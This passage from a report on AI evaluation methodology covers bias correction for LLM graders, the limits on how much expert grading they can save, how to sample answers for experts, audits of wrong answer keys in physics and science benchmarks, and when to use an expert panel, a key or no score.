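B leads by 8 points in raw pass rates, and the shared correction increases its lead to 13. With average scores, a shared correction subtracts the same amount from both systems, so the error in the gap between them doesn't change.

Fiedler (2026) found a real case, described in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with an answer key, so their true scores were known. Gemma was ahead by 4.8 points. A third model, Mistral Large, graded the answers:

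| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one correction for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, a separate correction for each | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference, separate corrections | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made the error much worse, yet its result looked conclusive. Separate corrections with the same formula avoided the false conclusion but were too imprecise to be useful. Prediction-powered inference put the right model ahead, but its estimate was three times the true lead, and its interval narrowly excluded the true value.

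The formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (known as Youden's *J*), explains much of this. *J* is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. It was 0.6 in the earlier example, but for Mistral Large it was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Dividing by 0.1 turns a one-point error in the pass rate into a ten-point error in the result.

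Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and *J* for each model, along with the difference in *J* between models, all with confidence intervals. If *J* is low or differs between models, researchers should make a weaker claim instead of looking for a method that gives a better result. A shared correction can mislead even when these diagnostics look good. On the mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in *J* included zero, and the two models were actually within half a point of each other. The shared correction still put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

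A more direct approach is to correct the automated estimate of the difference between two systems, A and B. For each question in the sample, researchers subtract B's expert score from A's, do the same with the automated scores, and apply prediction-powered inference to those differences. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that the share of human grades this saves is about the square of the correlation between the two sets of differences. A correlation of 0.6 saves about 36% of the grades, and one of 0.3 saves about 9%. The savings are this large only when automated scores are plentiful.

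In tests on six sets of machine translations that people had already graded, 95% intervals based on one language-model grader without correction contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. With correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals based on human grades alone.

Testing both systems on the same inputs, as the cuprate panel did with its questions, also helped. Using different inputs for each system raised the variance of the corrected estimates by 11 to 167% on average, depending on the dataset. Gao and colleagues also found that the usual significance test can produce too many false positives when the sample of human grades is small. A permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences to see how large a gap chance could produce, was more reliable in their simulations.

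### How much expert work a grader can save

The most capable models are the hardest to grade automatically, because the grader may be worse at the subject than the model it is grading. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when the grader is worse, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of expert grades needed by more than half. A team that would need 400 expert grades without automated grading would still need at least 200 with it, however many automated grades it collected.

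The proof has two steps. First, if *r* is the correlation between the grader's pass-or-fail verdicts and the experts', each expert grade can be worth at most

1 / (1 − *r*²)

grades without the automated grader. Second, if the grader agrees with the experts on at least half of the answers, but on no larger a share than the model gets right, *r*² cannot be more than 0.5. The maximum is therefore 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

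The usual gain is smaller. Suppose a model gets 80% of its answers right, and the automated grader correctly grades 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Then *r*² is 0.26, and combining 100 expert grades with the automated ones gives at most the precision of 136 expert grades alone.

High agreement between an automated grader and experts doesn't guarantee that the grader will save the experts any work, because much of the agreement can be due to chance when most answers are good. If 95% of a model's answers are good, a grader that passes a random 95% of them will agree with the experts about 90% of the time but save them no work.

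Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, a set of expert comparisons between chatbots. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Replacing these verdicts with the grader's probability for each answer helped somewhat, but the gain still stayed below two when the model under test was stronger than the grader.

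The limit assumes that experts give pass-or-fail verdicts that count as the truth, that they grade a random sample, and that the correction doesn't use information about question difficulty. It doesn't apply to the earlier example, which used scores from 0 to 2, so 100 grades could be worth 204 there.

The limit of two assumes that the grader is no better at judging than the model is at answering, which is the most important assumption for scientific answers. Checking whether an answer reports a specific heat peak is much easier than writing a good account of the cuprates, so an automated grader could save a lot of expert work on that item. If the grader made half as many mistakes in grading as the model made in answering, the limit would rise to four. But deciding whether a conclusion follows from conflicting evidence may be as hard as drawing it. The limit of two is more likely to apply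 to such items, where expert grades are most valuable.

### Choosing which answers go to the experts

Researchers first have to decide what share of the answers to send. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best fixed rate:

√(*c* × *e* / (*v* − *e*))

Here *c* is the cost of an automated grade divided by the cost of an expert grade, *e* is the average squared difference between the two grades, and *v* is the variance of the expert grades. In the earlier example, *v* is 0.49, and *e* is 0.25 after the researchers adjust the automated scores for their average error. If an automated grade costs a hundredth as much as an expert's, the best rate is about 10%. If *e* is nearly as large as *v*, the automated grader doesn't help and experts should grade everything.

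Researchers can do better by sending experts more of the answers that the automated grader is likely to get wrong, but they then have to allow for the uneven sampling. Suppose experts grade 35 of the 700 factual answers (5%) and 60 of the 300 answers about inference (20%), and the average differences are −0.10 and −0.60 as before. A simple average over the 95 answers is −0.42, which is far too large. Each factual answer in the sample stands for 20 answers and each one about inference stands for five, so the correct average is (35 × 20 × −0.10 + 60 × 5 × −0.60)/1,000 = −0.25.

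In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed about 40% of the usual budget to estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1. The expensive "expert" grades in that test came from another language model, so the figure may not apply to human experts. In a test with human grades, using the automated grader's uncertainty to choose which answers people would grade was only slightly better than choosing at random at a fixed rate, because the uncertainty estimates were poor. Random selection consistently beat using only the expensive grades, so it is a sensible choice when nobody knows where the automated grader makes mistakes.

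Asking an automated grader how confident it is may not help identify which of its grades experts should check. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) had a GPT-5.6 model predict the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from written descriptions. The model's average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, and 15 when the description was detailed and the predictions were almost perfect.

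Lail also separates two reasons for uncertainty about a grade. The automated grader may be unable to predict what experts would say, or it may correctly predict that they would disagree. More expert grades reduce only the first kind of uncertainty. Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labeled by 100 people according to whether one sentence followed from the other. Sending out the tenth of the pairs where the first kind of uncertainty seemed highest for more labels removed 83% more error than sending out those with the most total uncertainty. Choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels worked about as well as targeting the first kind.

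On a contested question, this advice can conflict with the previous method. Suppose experts split evenly over whether an answer's conclusion is justified, and the automated grader predicts the split. Another expert grade would reveal little about that answer, so Lail's method would have the expert grade a different one. Angelopoulos and colleagues' method, which estimates a system's average score, would collect more expert grades on such answers because single grades on them are noisy. Before choosing a method, researchers therefore need to decide whether they want to understand individual answers or estimate an average.

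A third possible goal is to measure how well the automated grader matches the experts. *Metric Match* (2026) uses scores from several models to look for a subset of answers on which the match will be close to its value for the whole collection.

Some researchers also choose the next comparison based on the results so far, for example by sending experts more pairs from the two systems closest in the ranking. Most of the correction methods assume that earlier results did not influence this choice. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a correction method for rankings that accounts for this influence.

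## Deciding whether a panel can replace an answer key

These corrections treat the experts' grades as the standard, just as ordinary marking treats the answer key. Answer keys are a useful comparison when deciding whether to trust a panel's grades, and audits of hard science tests have found a surprising number of wrong answers in the keys.

### How often the key is wrong

Most of these audits concern Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports a 2025 audit by the research organization FutureHouse. FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI analysis to compare answers with published literature, and judged about 29% of those in chemistry and biology incorrect or misleading.

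The test's makers give lower figures. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report that experts disagreed on 15.4% of questions overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert makes a question disputed. Much of the gap between the two audits may therefore come from how they counted.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the physics questions, all of which needed several steps of reasoning. They found 16 keys that were wrong or physically impossible, and dropped another 11 questions that were ill-posed or had more than one defensible answer. The key to one question about metal fatigue assumes a maximum of ten million load cycles, but one million is an equally standard choice, so a model that chose it would lose the point despite sound reasoning. Altogether,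 about a quarter of the 99 questions had one of these faults.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at Alibaba, reviewed the whole test in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, several models attempted each question eight times, and the team's own experts made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. The team revised 1,143 after two groups of experts had independently proposed repairs, and classed the other 689 as uncertain.

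Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, so 73% is not the share of keys that were bad. The published scores allow a better estimate. The revisions raised GPT-5.2's score by 9.95 percentage points on the full set of text-only questions, and by 38.04 points on those where the question or answer had changed. If the whole gain came from those questions, they make up 9.95/38.04, or 26%, of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models.

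The Alibaba team used models' answers to help identify wrong answer keys, so its corrections may favor answers that models tend to give. But three audits that used different methods all found faults in roughly a quarter of the questions they covered.

Sous and colleagues found even more faults in the physics questions. They audited the 98 of 202 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and blamed the question or key for 86 of the failures, the automated marking for four, and the model for eight. The reviewers, who were physics PhD students, counted a missing assumption as a fault if the answer depended on it. They could see the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review, either of which might have swayed them.

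The reviewers also disagreed with one another. Two of them labeled 84 of these questions and agreed on 60, or 71%. Because they blamed the question or answer key in nearly every label, much of that agreement could be due to chance. The published counts imply a chance-corrected agreement of at most about 0.36, close to the figure for the two NeurIPS committees. In 13 cases one reviewer blamed the question and the other blamed the model, so a third reviewer had to decide.

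After removing the 86 faulty questions, the researchers ran the models again, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Removing any 86 questions the model had failed from the set of 202 would have raised its score to about 82%, so how far the increase can be trusted depends on how accurate the reviewers' labels are.

### Why hard tests collect wrong keys

An answer key records a judgment that an expert made earlier, and often only one expert made it carefully. Each HLE contributor supplied a question, an answer and an explanation. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the test's contributors (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that one to three people with graduate degrees then reviewed each question and suggested improvements, and that organizers or expert reviewers approved the final selection. But reviewers did not have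 to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, so the contributor may be the only person who worked out the answer to a hard question.

The way the makers chose hard questions made this worse. Contributors tried each question on several leading models, and it went on to reviewers only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed, or roughly 19 in every 100. A question with a wrong key passes easily because a model's correct answer doesn't match the key. If four of every 100 drafts had wrong keys and all four passed, wrong keys would make up 4/19, or 21%, of the questions that reached reviewers.

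This kind of marking can also fail for reasons other than a wrong key. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), which examines nine tests, distinguishes between wrong keys, ambiguous questions, and grading faults, where a program rejects a correct answer because of its form. On PHYBench, another physics test, Sous and colleagues found that a program gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the key had √6*P*/18, which is the same value.

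### What a panel has to show

A panel's grades can serve as an answer key if another qualified panel would probably reach the same conclusions, and if some evidence besides the experts' agreement supports those conclusions.

The panel should fix its criteria before anyone sees the answers. Otherwise graders can adjust the standard, perhaps without noticing, to suit an answer they like. If they find a gap in the rubric after grading begins, the panel should change the rubric for every system, regrade all the answers, and publish both sets of results.

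Graders should score independently, and there should be enough of them to give a stable average. If the scores of individual answers matter and the graders are only as reliable as typical journal reviewers, that means about eight graders per answer.

The ranking should also stay the same when researchers leave out any one grader, or all the graders from one camp. Here are hypothetical average scores for three systems on a contested subject:

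| System | Supporter 1 | Supporter 2 | Skeptic 1 | Skeptic 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 6.50 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.25 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.25 |

System A leads, but leaving out the first supporter puts B ahead, 6.33 to 6.00. The supporters prefer A and the skeptics prefer B. System C comes last no matter which grader or camp is left out. This panel can therefore report that C is the worst of the three, but not whether A or B is the best.

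Some of the answers should contain known errors and others should be known to be sound, and the graders shouldn't be able to tell which ones these are. Researchers could plant a false citation in one answer and reverse the sign of a measured effect in another. The sound answers are needed to detect a panel that rejects too much. Twenty planted errors are enough to expose a careless panel, but too few to measure a good panel's detection rate precisely. If the graders catch 18, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 70% to 97%.

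Finally, at least some of the panel's verdicts need an outside check, such as a new measurement, an independent calculation or a formal proof. A second panel is a weaker check because its members may have learned the subject from the same papers.

Most answer keys would not meet the criteria on this list. HLE's reviewers worked with the author to improve each question, so their approval was not an independent solution. The physicists who audited CMT-Benchmark were more independent, because they had to outline their own approach before reading the official answer, but each problem had only one reviewer. Researchers should therefore compare a proposed panel with the key they could realistically get, including its likely errors.

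### Ranking today's systems

Ranking current systems is the easiest job for a panel, because a mistake that affects every system equally doesn't change their order. Wrong keys illustrate this too. Sous and colleagues tested three models on six physics tests before and after correcting the questions and marking. The order stayed the same on four tests, including these two:

| Test | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6-Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
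|---|---|---|---|
| HLE physics, original | 47.0% | 47.3% | 41.0% |
| HLE physics, corrected | 75.7% | 78.7% | 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark, original | 53.5% | 61.0% | 50.5% |
| CMT-Benchmark, corrected | 85.2% | 87.2% | 78.1% |

The models' ranking changed on the other two benchmarks. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol went from last place (26.5%) to first (90.2%), mainly because the marking program had rejected correct answers written in a different form. It also overtook Gemini on UGPhysics, a set of undergraduate problems.

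The audit may have caused part of that second change. On UGPhysics, it covered only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, so deleting the faulty ones took no points from that model but may have taken some from Gemini. Human graders could introduce a similar bias if they reconsidered their scores only when one developer complained.

### Certifying a single answer

A panel's mistakes can't average out when it certifies a single answer, such as an argument that a company plans to rely on. The panel also needs to check the reasoning as well as the conclusion. In Yeadon and colleagues' study, 24 of the 154 model-written physics solutions that reached the correct answer contained a false step.

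Specialists also find it harder to agree about reasoning than about results. Yeadon and colleagues compared physicists' labels with those from a separate review by language models. The labels matched on whether the final answer was correct for 95.6% of solutions, and on whether any step was false for 79.3%. When both sets of labels included a false step, they placed the first error at the same step only 51.4% of the time. In an earlier trial with six human graders, pairs agreed on the exact location 43.4% of the time.

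More reviewers help if they make different mistakes. Suppose 16% of answers contain a false step, about the same share as in that study, and each of three reviewers independently catches 70% of the errors. All three would miss only 0.3³, or 2.7%, of them. If they never rejected a sound answer, about 0.5% of the approved answers would be flawed. But if nobody in the field can yet recognize a tenth of the errors, the share rises to 2.3%, and adding reviewers cannot bring it below 1.9%.

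A majority vote is also the wrong rule for certification. If two physicists approve an answer and a third objects that a later experiment overturned its main evidence, the objection should prevail if it is correct. The panel should certify an answer only when someone has resolved every serious objection. It should also state what it checked, because specialists can support a claim like "no error in the derivation, given these three assumptions" but may not be able to support "the theory is correct."

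### Tracking progress over years

A panel is least useful for tracking progress, because its members and their standards change along with the systems. For example, a 2024 panel might give a system an average of 1.2 out of 2, and a different panel might give its successor 1.5 three years later. If the new panel would have given the old answers 0.9, the improvement is 0.6 points, twice the difference between the published scores. If it would have given them 1.5, there has been no improvement.

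To compare a new system with one graded in 2024, the new panel has to grade a sample of the old answers along with the new ones. Both systems are then held to the same standard, but that standard includes discoveries made since 2024, so an old answer that fairly described the evidence at the time may deserve a lower score today. The comparison still shows which system would be more useful to a physicist now, but the difference may be partly because the newer system had more recent papers to learn from. Graders may also recognize the older system by its style. The next panel will have to grade both sets again.

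Answer keys also change. Zhai and colleagues' revisions raised GPT-5.2's score from 33.4% to 43.3% with no change in the model, so a chart that mixed the two versions would show progress that never happened. If only the key has changed, a program can quickly re-mark the saved answers, but if a question's wording has changed, researchers have to rerun the old models, which may no longer be possible. Phan and colleagues plan a version called HLE-Rolling that will keep changing. This can keep the test difficult for longer, but it makes scores from different years harder to compare.

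### Cost and shelf life

Researchers pay for an answer key mostly upfront, but they pay for a panel each time they test a system. Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes, an average of $200 for each of its 2,500 published questions. Contributors could also become co-authors. Marking another model against the finished key costs very little.

The expert time a panel needs grows with the number of systems it grades. If three experts each spend ten minutes on an answer, every new system adds half an hour per question. If writing and checking a key would take four hours per question, the key takes less time once there are more than eight systems. A panel may therefore suit a single comparison of a few systems, while a public leaderboard with dozens of models needs a key or an automated grader.

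A panel's grades also go out of date quickly because they apply only to the answers it graded. The answers in the cuprate study were 15 months old when Google announced the paper. The questions and lists of expected findings stay useful longer, since later evaluators can reuse them with an automated grader if the panel publishes them along with its scores.

### Turning expert knowledge into checkable problems

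Researchers can also have specialists write problems with definite answers. Some of the physicists behind the cuprate study did this. Venugopalan and Kim call it a more rigorous way to evaluate models in condensed matter theory, the study of how large numbers of interacting particles behave.

An international panel wrote the 50 original problems in *CMT-Benchmark* (Pan, Berg and colleagues, 2025), spending hours on each. Panel members worked in a shared spreadsheet that ran their drafts on four models, and they revised the problems until the models failed. Another member then checked each solution. A program marks only the final answer and gives no partial credit. It can recognize equivalent formulas even when they contain quantum operators, for which *AB* and *BA* may differ.

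This format can test some kinds of professional judgment. One problem lists standard methods and asks which are provably efficient for finding the lowest-energy properties of more than 200 quantum spins, first in one dimension and then in two. A physicist makes a choice like that before starting a calculation.

The problems were hard at first. GPT-5 solved 30% of them, the average for 17 models was 11.4%, and 18 of the problems went unsolved. About eleven months later, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 61.0% on the original problems and 87.2% on the repaired ones.

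One of the repairs shows how a wrong key can lead to a wrong conclusion about models. The problem describes quantum spins in two magnetic fields and asks which of four statements are true. One statement is that the spins go through a symmetry-breaking transition at some strength of the first field. This is true if the second field is zero and false otherwise, but the statement doesn't specify which. The original key did not list this statement as true. The physicist who audited the problem added the missing assumptions and changed the key to include it. Pan and colleagues had cited what appears to be the same problem as evidence that models misjudge basic symmetries, but some of those models may just have read the statement differently.

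A question's wording has to specify every convention the answer depends on. One question in the original CritPt physics test asks for the energy of a magnetic model without saying which of two common definitions of spin to use, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. Sous and colleagues found faults in 21 of the 56 CritPt problems they audited. Anthropic separately obtained expert corrections to 31 of the test's problem statements, so these faults were probably not just one group's opinion.

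Even a flawless set of such problems would leave out reasoning and contested questions. The marking program doesn't check reasoning, so it would have given full credit to all 24 of the flawed solutions that Yeadon and colleagues found. Contested questions are excluded because Pan and colleagues required every problem to have a single verifiable solution.

Breaking a contested question into checkable parts makes it easier. The cuprate panel asked for the evidence supporting a quantum critical point. A test writer could instead ask at what doping the specific heat peaks in a particular compound. A program could mark the number, but the model would no longer have to work out that the specific heat matters. The systems in the cuprate study fell short at making that kind of connection unaided.

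### Choosing a method, or no score

Sometimes it is best to give no score. Zhai and colleagues kept their 689 uncertain questions in a separate group and labeled each with the source of the uncertainty and the expertise needed to resolve it. Some questions depended on unusual assumptions, and the experts could not agree on others.

Guessing the answers to the 689 unsettled questions could make a model's score look much more certain than it is. If a model gets half of the 1,811 settled questions right, its score on all 2,500 could be anywhere from 36% to 64%, depending on the correct answers to the other 689. Researchers can instead report the 50% on the settled questions and state how many they left out.

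| Kind of question | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One settled answer, such as the doping at which a known transition occurs | Answer key | Anyone can repeat the marking, but a second expert should first solve the question without seeing the key |
| A long answer whose necessary contents specialists agree on | Rubric with an automated grader | Looking for a stated finding takes little judgment, and a random sample of expert grades can correct the average |
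| Which of two experiments would better test an idea | Expert panel | The grader has to work out what each experiment would reveal, and automated grades have matched chemists' less well on this |
| How well an answer weighs the evidence on a contested question | Expert panel, with separate results for each camp | A combined average could hide opposite rankings |
| Which side of a contested question is right | No score | The grades would show what the graders believe |
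| Whether an untested idea will work | No score until someone tries it | Reviewers' expectations have been poor predictors, though researchers can record them as forecasts |
| A question that experts can't agree is well posed | No score until someone repairs it | The verdict would depend on how the grader read the question |
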